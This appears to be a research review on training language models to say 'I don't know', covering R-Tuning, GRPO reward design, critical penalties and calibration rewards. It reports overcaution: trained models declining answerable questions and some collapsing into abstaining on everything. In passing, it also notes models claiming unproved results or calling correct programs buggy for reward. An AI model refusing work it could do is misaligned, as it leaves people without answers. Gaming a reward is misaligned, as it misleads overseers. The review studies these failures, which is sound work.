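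GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, but it only loosely influenced when the model abstained. The model could have used it to choose much better which questions to answer. A rough calculation suggests that if GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest confidence, over 90% of its answers would have been right.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether low confidence causes a model to abstain by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They added either a pattern typical of high confidence or its opposite. At the highest strength tested, Gemma abstained on 7% of questions with the high-confidence pattern and 66.5% with its opposite. But the researchers had derived the pattern partly from how likely the model was to abstain, so adding it may have affected abstention directly as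 well as through confidence.

Gemma's accuracy was 59% when it abstained most and 54% when it abstained least, so whatever controlled its abstention poorly predicted whether its answers were right.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating a confidence threshold in the question. When researchers tried this with GPT-4o, it abstained more as the threshold rose. The same instruction barely affected Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so they tried 20 other wordings. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

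### What training can use

If a model has a useful internal signal of uncertainty, a reward or an instruction can get it to say "I don't know" based on that signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence sharpened a signal it already had, making it less confident when it was wrong without reducing its accuracy. Models may not learn to express their uncertainty without this kind of intervention. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model of classical Chinese whose internal uncertainty didn't affect its wording, although its training text included expressions of doubt.

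Without a useful signal, training can change only how often the model abstains. The table shows what would happen if a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right withheld the 50 answers with the lowest scores on its internal signal. The AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.93 are those of the best probe in Cheang and colleagues' experiment. The calculation assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

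| Signal's AUROC | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no signal) | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| 0.69 | 32 | 18 | 64% | 14 | −22 |
| 0.93 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 36 | 22 |

A model that answered everything would score −100 at λ = 3, so a harsh penalty rewards abstention even when the model has no signal. But such a model would score highest by never answering, and training could push it towards that.

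Cheang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it had got wrong. When trained and tested on errors that depended only weakly on the subject's name, the model refused 82% of new questions, but it refused only 33% when the errors depended strongly on the name. For mistakes such as Obama's birthplace, they recommend checking the answer against an outside source, because the model's internal activity is too weak a sign that the answer is wrong.

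## What does fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples do?

Cheang and colleagues used a simple training method from 2023 to teach Llama-3-8B to refuse questions it had got wrong. The method makes models abstain far more often, but they also stop answering some questions they would have got right.

### The basic recipe

Researchers ask the model a set of questions with known answers. They keep the correct answer as the training reply for each question the model gets right, and replace it with "I don't know" for each one it gets wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the whole set.

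Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *R-Tuning*. Their main version keeps the correct answer in every example and adds "I am sure" if the model originally got the question right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. When the model is unsure, the user gets a guess with a warning, as interviewers sometimes do from older children. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" was a variant, but later papers usually mean this variant by "R-Tuning".

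Asking each question once is a crude test of knowledge, because a model can guess correctly or get a question wrong despite knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure", which requires no answer key.

The R-Tuning paper tested three small models on questions that contradicted common sense or used made-up concepts. After R-Tuning, the models refused 87–99% of these questions. The original models refused only 2–28%, even though the instructions allowed them to refuse. This comparison makes the training look more effective than it should, for two reasons. The original models were only pretrained, so they hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The test also had no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

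### Why the labels must match the model

Researchers can't use one standard list of hard questions for every model, because models differ in which questions they can answer. Training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer teaches it to withhold those answers, while training it to answer questions it can't teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the second danger in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different sets of facts and tested each copy on other questions.

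The copies learned unknown facts slowly, and the harm appeared once they had learned them. Early in training, a copy that saw only unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts PaLM 2 had known best. By the time it had memorised all its training examples, its accuracy had fallen to 55.8%. The accuracy of a copy trained on facts that PaLM 2 had sometimes got right fell only from 98.4% to 97.5%.

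The harm also spread to kinds of questions outside the training set. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could lead to more mistakes about who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning a habit of giving answers its existing knowledge didn't support.

Relabelling the unknown facts as "I don't know" largely prevented this. In one training set, half of the facts were unknown. A copy trained on the correct answers to all of them answered every test question and got 43% right, falling to 39% with longer training. A copy trained on the relabelled set answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and longer training didn't lower its accuracy. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57.

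*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains why the label matters so much. When a model can't predict the answer to an unfamiliar question in training, the best it can do is learn what replies to such questions usually look like. It then gives similar replies to new unfamiliar questions.

They showed this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was either B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model favoured B and C about equally, even when the right answer was A or D.

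A model can learn to fall back on "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained one model on data that paired unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. They trained another with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned them without regard to what the model knew. That model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

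### How many right answers are lost

Matching the labels doesn't prevent a model from abstaining too often. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which the share of trivia questions a model answered correctly fell from 45% to 29% after this kind of training.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with R-Tuning. They asked the model each training question 256 times and relabelled the question only if the model never got it right. The table shows average results on four tests of factual knowledge, with and without documents retrieved by search.

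As with the instructions to children, the last two columns show how large the penalty λ must be to justify the lost right answers. The first of these columns is for this training, and the second is for a model that skips questions at random.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Training pays if λ exceeds | Random skipping pays if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7%, 9.8% | 61.4%, 11.3% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
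| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1%, 19.9% | 53.1%, 33.5% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 38.6%, 37.7% | 46.5%, 35.6% | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7%, 40.1% | 54.1%, 48.8% | 0 | 0.70 |

Without documents, Qwen lost more than half of its right answers but more than four-fifths of its wrong ones. Llama did no better than if it had skipped questions at random. Abstention explains only part of the loss, because the fine-tuning itself apparently made Llama's answers worse. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the correct answers with no "I don't know" labels, it answered every question and still got only 24.8% right.

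When the model was given documents to answer from, the training barely reduced the number of right answers. Perhaps a model can more easily detect that an answer is missing from a document it is given than from its own memory. For models that use search, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts the training method so that the labels reflect what the model can answer with the documents it retrieves.

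Zhu and colleagues identify two ways this kind of fine-tuning causes over-abstention. One is that very similar questions can receive opposite labels. A model may correctly give one minor politician's birthplace but not another's, so it is trained to answer one question and to respond "I don't know" to an almost identical one. The other is that a model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning. They briefly trained a model on questions it already answered well, then rechecked the multiple-choice questions on which it had given the correct option a probability below 50%. That probability had risen for 69% of them. Some questions may therefore become answerable during training while still labeled "I don't know".

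To deal with both causes, they dropped questions on which the model was improving and used "I don't know" only where its answers were also uncertain. This was meant to reduce over-abstention, but the resulting models gave fewer right answers than models trained with the basic recipe in seven of eight comparisons. They also gave fewer wrong answers in seven of the eight, and the trade was usually worthwhile if mistakes do serious harm. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also tries to improve the labels by basing them on the model's internal beliefs.

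Gee and colleagues, like Saywitz and Moan-Hardie, dealt with over-abstention in children by also encouraging them to answer. Fine-tuning data for models has from the start included questions the model should answer. These examples are necessary, because a model trained only on "I don't know" would learn to say nothing else, but they clearly aren't enough to prevent over-abstention.

There is little direct evidence on the best ratio of "I don't know" examples to ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues used four to one. At that ratio, their basic method lowered the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly by 21 percentage points on trivia but only 3 on multiple-choice questions. The ratio alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model over-abstains.

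### Telling a model or training it

Telling a model that it may abstain takes much less work than training it to. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B. For the first, they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. For the second, they fine-tuned one copy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and another on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers. Neither copy was trained on the other two tests.

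| Test | Original: right, wrong | Told it may abstain: right, wrong | Fine-tuned: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.8, 33.2 | 53.9, 20.8 | 45.4, 13.2 |
| Natural Questions (open questions, new) | 40.3, 59.7 | 31.1, 38.6 | 17.2, 25.6 |
| MMLU | 66.8, 33.1 | 50.0, 17.0 | 63.9, 21.6 |
| ARC (multiple choice, new) | 80.6, 19.5 | 65.3, 14.4 | 79.4, 16.2 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better than the instruction on multiple-choice questions. It removed mostly wrong answers on both MMLU and ARC, while the instruction removed about as many right answers as wrong ones on MMLU and three times as many right answers as wrong ones on ARC.

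On TriviaQA, the instruction and the training both removed about as many right answers as wrong ones, as the rule did with the maltreated children in McWilliams and colleagues' second study. On Natural Questions, the instruction did better. The fine-tuned model answered fewer than half of the questions and got 40% of those right, the same percentage as the original model got when it answered all of them.

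The fine-tuned model may still not have skipped at random. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia answers, without any "I don't know" labels, cut its right answers on Natural Questions to 21%, so the training may have damaged its answers and sensible skipping may have made up for some of that. Zhu and colleagues adjusted all the model's parameters for open questions but only a small added set for multiple choice, which might explain why multiple choice suffered less. With the older Llama 2, the instruction and the training did about equally well on Natural Questions.

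Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) made a broader comparison in *Abstain-R1*, using Qwen2.5 3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions lacked necessary information, rested on false premises or had no known answer. Whether to abstain therefore depended on the question, not on what the model knew, so they could use one set of example replies, written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the 4,600 examples were answerable. For the rest, the reply was "I don't know" followed by an explanation of what was missing or a request for it.

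The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions, most from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples. The RL model had first gone through the fine-tuning, and RL also rewarded it for identifying what was missing.

| Method | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told it may abstain | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
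| Told, with five worked examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuned on more examples | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then RL | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Permission to say "I don't know" helped very little on its own. The model said it twice as often to answerable questions as to unanswerable ones. Adding five worked examples to the instructions helped a lot, much as the example about the grandmother's age helped young children when permission alone had not. In a pilot study, a single unanswerable example was enough to make the model abstain, and one unanswerable example with four answerable ones gave the best balance.

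Worked examples don't help every model. They raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 57% to 66% in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but barely changed it in a 7-billion-parameter version.

Liang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a stronger improvement than worked examples. The table supports this only for answerable questions, where the fine-tuned model got more right and abstained less. On unanswerable questions, worked examples led to more abstention than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on more examples produced the most abstention of any method, but also the most over-abstention and the fewest right answers. RL struck the best balance, though a user who cared only about unanswerable questions would prefer the extra fine-tuning.

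Learning to abstain had a drawback even with RL. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training, the model answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly and hardly ever declined one, but it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

Over-abstention seems to vary by subject. In maths, the RL model abstained on 69% of unanswerable problems, up from 6% in the original model, while abstention on answerable ones fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. On world-knowledge questions, abstention rose from 21% to 59% on unanswerable ones, but also from 22% to 39% on answerable ones. The text of a maths problem shows whether a number is missing, while a question about the world usually looks the same whether or not anyone could answer it. The RL training set also consisted of maths problems, which probably improved the maths results.

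### Tests unlike the training examples

A model that has learned to abstain on one set of questions may not abstain sensibly on another. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, but their results were mixed. They measured how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones on subjects left out of training. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons.

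Wei and colleagues trained the models only on questions from CRAG, so the other three tests were new to them. Qwen abstained even more often on the new tests (between 76% and 97% of questions) than on the CRAG test (64%). Llama's training transferred poorly to Natural Questions, where its right answers fell by 18 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 7.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a new way of rewarding abstention and report a similar difference between models. They fine-tuned models on 656 questions from CRAG and tested them on AbstentionBench, the large collection by Kirichenko and colleagues. Their main measure, F1, is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions that call for it and seldom on others.

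The detailed results cover six kinds of question. With Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning scored best or tied for best on three of the six. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored worst of five methods on five of the six. For example, on false-premise questions that called for abstention, the R-Tuned Qwen abstained 90% of the time and the R-Tuned Llama 46%.

Pan and colleagues suggest that R-Tuning depends on how well the original model follows instructions. But the results for the five methods were often close, and the researchers trained each model only once. The comparison also leaves out the original models, so some of Qwen's success may predate the training.

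Abstain-R1 compares its RL model only with untrained models on new tests, so its published results don't show whether fine-tuning or worked examples would have carried over equally well. One of these tests was the set of 1,032 unanswerable questions that Shi and colleagues also used, which includes philosophical questions and matters of opinion. The original model already abstained on 82% of them, and the RL model abstained on 91%. On the other new test, abstention rose from 30% to 40% on questions that called for it, but only from 15% to 17% on answerable questions. Most of the 10-point gain came from questions about well-known and obscure facts, and abstention didn't increase on the exam questions.

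By contrast, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces abstention back to individual training examples, cites evidence that abstention learned through fine-tuning carries over poorly to new subjects and models. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning can weaken abstention a model already had.

The largest losses appear in *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether models know when to abstain if they can draw on both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. It includes two Trust-Align models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and the share it got right fell from 49% to 23%. The 7-billion-parameter model had similar losses. Abstain-R1 still attempted at least 79% of the answerable questions.

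The smaller Trust-Align model declined 395 answerable questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 43% of those correctly, compared with about 57% of the questions it still attempted afterwards, so it was somewhat better than chance at choosing what to skip. The larger model declined 401 questions, 52% of which it had previously answered correctly. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by continuing to answer them.

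*DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning makes models abstain more often but doesn't improve the tradeoff between answering and abstaining. The results from the two Trust-Align models and Llama 3's trivia results fit that conclusion. The multiple-choice results don't, because fine-tuning there removed many wrong answers and few correct ones, even on a test the model had never trained on.

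## What happens when the reward pays for abstaining?

Fine-tuning requires researchers to decide in advance which questions a model should decline. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies as it trains, so with a suitable reward the model could learn which questions to decline. Most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

### Comparing replies within a group

GRPO samples several replies to the same question, often eight, and a grader gives each reply a reward. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward to get that reply's advantage. It then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. The standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

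Suppose two of the eight replies are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". The table compares a two-way reward, which treats abstaining as a mistake, with a three-way reward. The table leaves out the division.

| Reply | Number | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
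| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The two-way reward discourages abstaining as much as a wrong answer. The three-way reward encourages abstaining here because wrong answers outnumber right ones.

More generally, if c of the n replies are right, w are wrong and a wrong answer loses λ points, the average reward is (c − λw)/n. Abstaining earns 0, so its advantage is positive when c < λw, which is the same as

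**c / (c + w) < λ / (1 + λ).**

The left side is the share of the model's attempts that were right, and the right side is the break-even confidence. GRPO therefore applies the break-even rule to each question using the model's actual success rate, without anyone telling the model what λ is. But GRPO can only reinforce replies the model gives, so a model that never says "I don't know" cannot learn to say it this way.

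### Changing only the reward

Wei and colleagues used this three-way reward, with λ = 1, in TruthRL. They also trained the same models on the same questions with the two-way reward. The table shows the average percentages of right and wrong answers on four tests of factual knowledge. The models abstained on nearly all the other questions.

| Model | Before RL: right, wrong | Two-way reward: right, wrong | Three-way reward: right, wrong |
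|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7, 61.4 | 28.6, 70.6 | 18.6, 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1, 53.1 | 36.7, 63.3 | 31.0, 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 38.6, 46.5 | 47.9, 50.1 | 37.6, 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7, 54.1 | 52.2, 47.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |

With the two-way reward, the models abstained on at most 2% of questions, down from 8–16%. Abstention rose with the other reward, even though all the training questions had answers in both cases. This helps explain why ordinary RL reduced abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, where either the reward or the use of solvable training problems could have been responsible. The reward must account for much of the effect, as Kalai and colleagues argued.

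Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. R-Tuning produced fewer right answers than the three-way reward in three of the four cases and about as many in the fourth.

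The models seem to have learned which questions to decline. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after three-way training, while the two-way version was wrong nearly every time. The abstaining also didn't spread to questions the model could answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three-way model abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuned model, trained on the same factual questions, abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

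Wei and colleagues also looked at questions that name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", because these are especially likely to produce wrong answers. Training lowered the share of wrong answers from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly by raising the share of right answers from 49.5% to 68.9%. Abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so the result is weak evidence that a three-way reward makes models abstain on closed questions.

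Another experiment varied the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, then answering has the higher expected reward when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama, when given documents, on CRAG, the test whose questions it had trained on.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
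|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Abstention rose gradually with the reward, but the last increase in the reward eliminated more right answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but their score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same penalty that this reward assumes. If the score subtracted three points instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would have scored higher.

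### Adjusting the reward to the question

Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method, TIAR, uses the same three-way reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each "I don't know", where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that were right. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt failed to −1 when every attempt succeeded.

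They first tried building this adjustment into the reward. On hard questions, that raised the group's average reward and so reduced the credit for the occasional right answer. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points, so they instead applied the adjustment after computing the advantages.

TIAR made little difference compared with the plain three-way reward. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher on 17 of the 31 sets of questions in AbstentionBench, using the measure that rewards abstaining only where appropriate. It was more accurate on 11 of the 24 sets with reference answers, and average accuracy was almost identical (72.6% and 72.7%). On maths problems with missing information, it abstained on 63.8% of those it should have declined, compared with 65.5% for the plain reward. Both declined 46.7% of the questions with false premises.

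This is probably because the plain three-way reward already gives abstaining a positive advantage when fewer than half the attempts are right, and TIAR's 1 − 2p̂ changes sign at the same point. TIAR therefore strengthens the existing incentive to abstain without changing which questions it applies to.

The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise. Accuracy on one set of questions about recent facts was 54–56% with no adjustment, at half strength and at full strength, but fell to 37% at 0.3 of full strength. They attribute the drop to unstable training, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

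### Rewarding abstention only on unanswerable questions

Abstain-R1, the model Liang and colleagues trained, learned from a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable maths problems. The reward depended on which kind the problem was:

| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
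| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable problem, abstaining gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, so a model that recognises a problem as answerable should always guess, however little it knows. Unlike TruthRL's reward, which trains a model to detect doubtful answers, this one trains it to detect defective questions. It also requires somebody to label each training problem as answerable or not.

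How much the model over-abstained after RL depended on the penalty for declining an answerable problem.

| Penalty for declining an answerable problem | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty, the reward gave little incentive to risk answering, and the model declined more than a third of the answerable questions. Either penalty restored its right answers but made it abstain less often on unanswerable questions.

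RL also taught the original model to abstain without fine-tuning first. It raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 65.1% and lowered it on answerable ones from 18.8% to 12.5%. Fine-tuning seems to have mattered mainly for the explanations. The model trained with RL alone correctly explained what was wrong with only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the model trained with both.

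### The critical penalty

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering altogether. Bottman and Oblomkov tested when this happens with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that all have answers. They told the model to give a number, or to say "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Before RL, the model abstained on 2% of problems and got 70.1% of the rest right.

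The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that answers everything and is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, while one that never answers earns 0. The two do equally well at the critical penalty,

**λ\* = p / (1 − p) = 0.701 / 0.299 ≈ 2.34.**

This is the break-even formula solved for λ, using the model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence in a particular answer. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties and then tested it on 500 new problems.

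| Penalty λ | Relative to λ* | Break-even confidence | Training runs | Problems declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before RL. It was presumably more than 90% likely to solve most of these, so it should have kept answering them. At the two lowest penalties, it made the opposite mistake: it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been below the break-even confidence.

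Under a harsh rule, children erred in the other direction and took too many risks. In Koriat and colleagues' prize game, they withheld only a third of their answers even when one mistake would lose them all their points. They could still weigh each question separately.

### Why abstention spread to every problem

GRPO compares replies to one problem at a time, but this doesn't ensure that the model learns to decline hard problems and answer easy ones. The same parameters produce its replies to every problem, so an adjustment made for one changes its behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov approximate the effect of a training step on a given problem by adding up the contributions from all the problems in the batch, each weighted by how similarly that problem and the given one depend on the parameters. If all these weights are about equal, the model's behaviour shifts in the same direction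 on every problem, either towards declining or towards answering.

In an invented set of 100 problems, the model always solves 60 and solves each of the other 40 a quarter of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The table shows its average reward for answering.

| Penalty λ | Each easy problem | Each hard problem | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1 | −0.19 | 0.52 |
| 9.4 | 1 | −6.8 | −2.1 |

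At either penalty, the best policy is to answer the easy problems and decline the hard ones, which earns 0.6 per problem. But if a training step raises or lowers the chance of answering for all problems together, the average reward for answering determines the direction. The model then learns to answer everything at the low penalty and nothing at the high one.

In another experiment, two models judged whether short Python programs were correct, and the researchers measured how much updates spilled over between programs, which they hadn't done for the maths problems. A model could call a program correct for a small guaranteed reward, or call it buggy and get a larger reward if it gave an input on which the program failed. Updates on buggy programs changed the models' verdicts on correct programs about as much as updates on correct ones did. When the researchers trained one of the models only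 on buggy programs, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 steps.

Rewarding bug reports too heavily had a similar effect even when the training included correct programs. When honest attempts to report a bug earned, on average, three times the reward for calling the program correct, both models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

A model that has stopped answering may also be unable to recover. If all eight replies to a problem are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. At the highest penalty in the maths experiment, answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80 in one run and 40 and 50 in the other. The model's accuracy when it answered had risen to 77–80%, still below the 90% it needed.

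### When accuracy improves in time

At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model still answered 94% of the problems, although the simple prediction was that it would stop answering. Its accuracy on the problems it answered had passed the required 75% within 40 steps, so answering now earned more reward on average than abstaining.

Training was making the model better at maths, not just teaching it to skip hard problems. At the lowest penalty, where it skipped almost nothing, its accuracy also rose from about 71% to 79%.

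The same run also showed a little selective abstention, so the results are not strictly all or nothing. The model declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before RL, and 1% of the rest. The researchers did not test penalties between 1.25 and 4 times the critical one, where a model might either become more selective or stop answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's improvement and the disappearance of its attempts. They tested the idea on the logic puzzles from their probe experiment. An unproved "derivable" earned a guaranteed reward, while an honest "it doesn't follow" earned one only if a program accepted the model's proof. In a control condition, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the probability fixed at its starting value. When honest attempts initially earned 95% as much as the unproved claim, all four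 models rewarded by the program recovered and ended up honest on 68–85% of these puzzles. All four models rewarded at random almost entirely stopped answering honestly. The program rewarded valid proofs, so the models got better at them, while the random rewards did not favor better proofs.

This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it as the model improves. A model with 79% accuracy has a critical penalty of about 3.8, so it could keep answering under a penalty that might have stopped it from answering at 70%. The researchers tried the equivalent on the logic puzzles. Three models first trained under a more favourable reward stayed at least 67% honest under a harsher one, while models trained under the harsher reward from the start fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. The researchers didn't test such a schedule for abstention, but they cite a 2026 method called KARL. Its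 developers found that a fixed three-way reward made early over-abstention persist, so they separated an exploratory stage from the stage that teaches the model when to abstain.

### Why TruthRL didn't stop answering

When TruthRL gave a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the incentive was the same as a penalty of λ = 3 with no reward for abstaining. Llama initially answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, so its critical penalty was about 1.1. The effective penalty was nearly three times that, yet the trained model declined to answer only a third of the questions.

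One possible reason is that the model had documents to answer from. If a model can easily detect that a document lacks the answer, an update on that question may have less effect on questions whose documents contain the answer.

Another difference is that Wei and colleagues divided the advantages by the group's standard deviation, while Bottman and Oblomkov did not. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know" and the eighth is an answer. After the division, the answer's advantage is about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov credit Che and colleagues (2026) with showing that the effective penalty then becomes 1, so the model needs only 50% confidence to answer. The division may therefore have kept TruthRL from abstaining on everything, but designers who use it can't rely on the chosen penalty to set the confidence threshold.

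TruthRL did collapse when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded its answers with a simple rule-based checker. It then abstained on about 96% of questions and gave almost no right answers, even though the penalty was only 1. The checker probably rejects right answers that don't match the expected wording, which lowers the model's measured accuracy and therefore the critical penalty. An unreliable grader can thus have the same effect as an excessive penalty.

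### Training with many penalties

A fixed penalty teaches a model one threshold, but different users may need different ones. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so if the model has probability p of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 > 2t − 1, or p > t. The stated t is therefore the break-even confidence, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Training across many values of t rewards the model for estimating p, since no fixed pattern of answering or abstaining works for all of them.

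Other methods change the reward as training proceeds. *UCPO* adjusts the reward for expressing uncertainty according to the model's progress and the question's difficulty. It also computes advantages separately for definite and uncertain answers, so that a change in one doesn't distort the other. *UCPO* reports better reliability on maths and general tasks.

Changing the penalty between training runs doesn't by itself produce selective abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which over-abstention was temporary under one penalty, but abstention became total under a harsher one.

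### Scoring stated confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward. If the model states a confidence of q, it earns

**1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.**

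If the model states a confidence of q = 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

The squared penalty, known as the Brier score, matters because it can't exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty would also favour honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. With the logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would score about -0.19 on average if it answered honestly, but 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of zero. With the squared penalty, the honest answer would score 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one would still score 0.

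The reward is also higher when a model's confidence distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. In the invented set of 100 problems, a model that always gave 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated overall, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. It would earn 0.49 per problem on average. A model that gave 100% confidence on the easy problems and 25% on the hard ones would earn 0.625.

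Damani and colleagues found that RLCR substantially improved calibration without lowering accuracy, on both the kinds of question used in training and others. Ordinary RL made calibration worse. Weighting answers by the model's stated confidence also improved accuracy, which suggests that this confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

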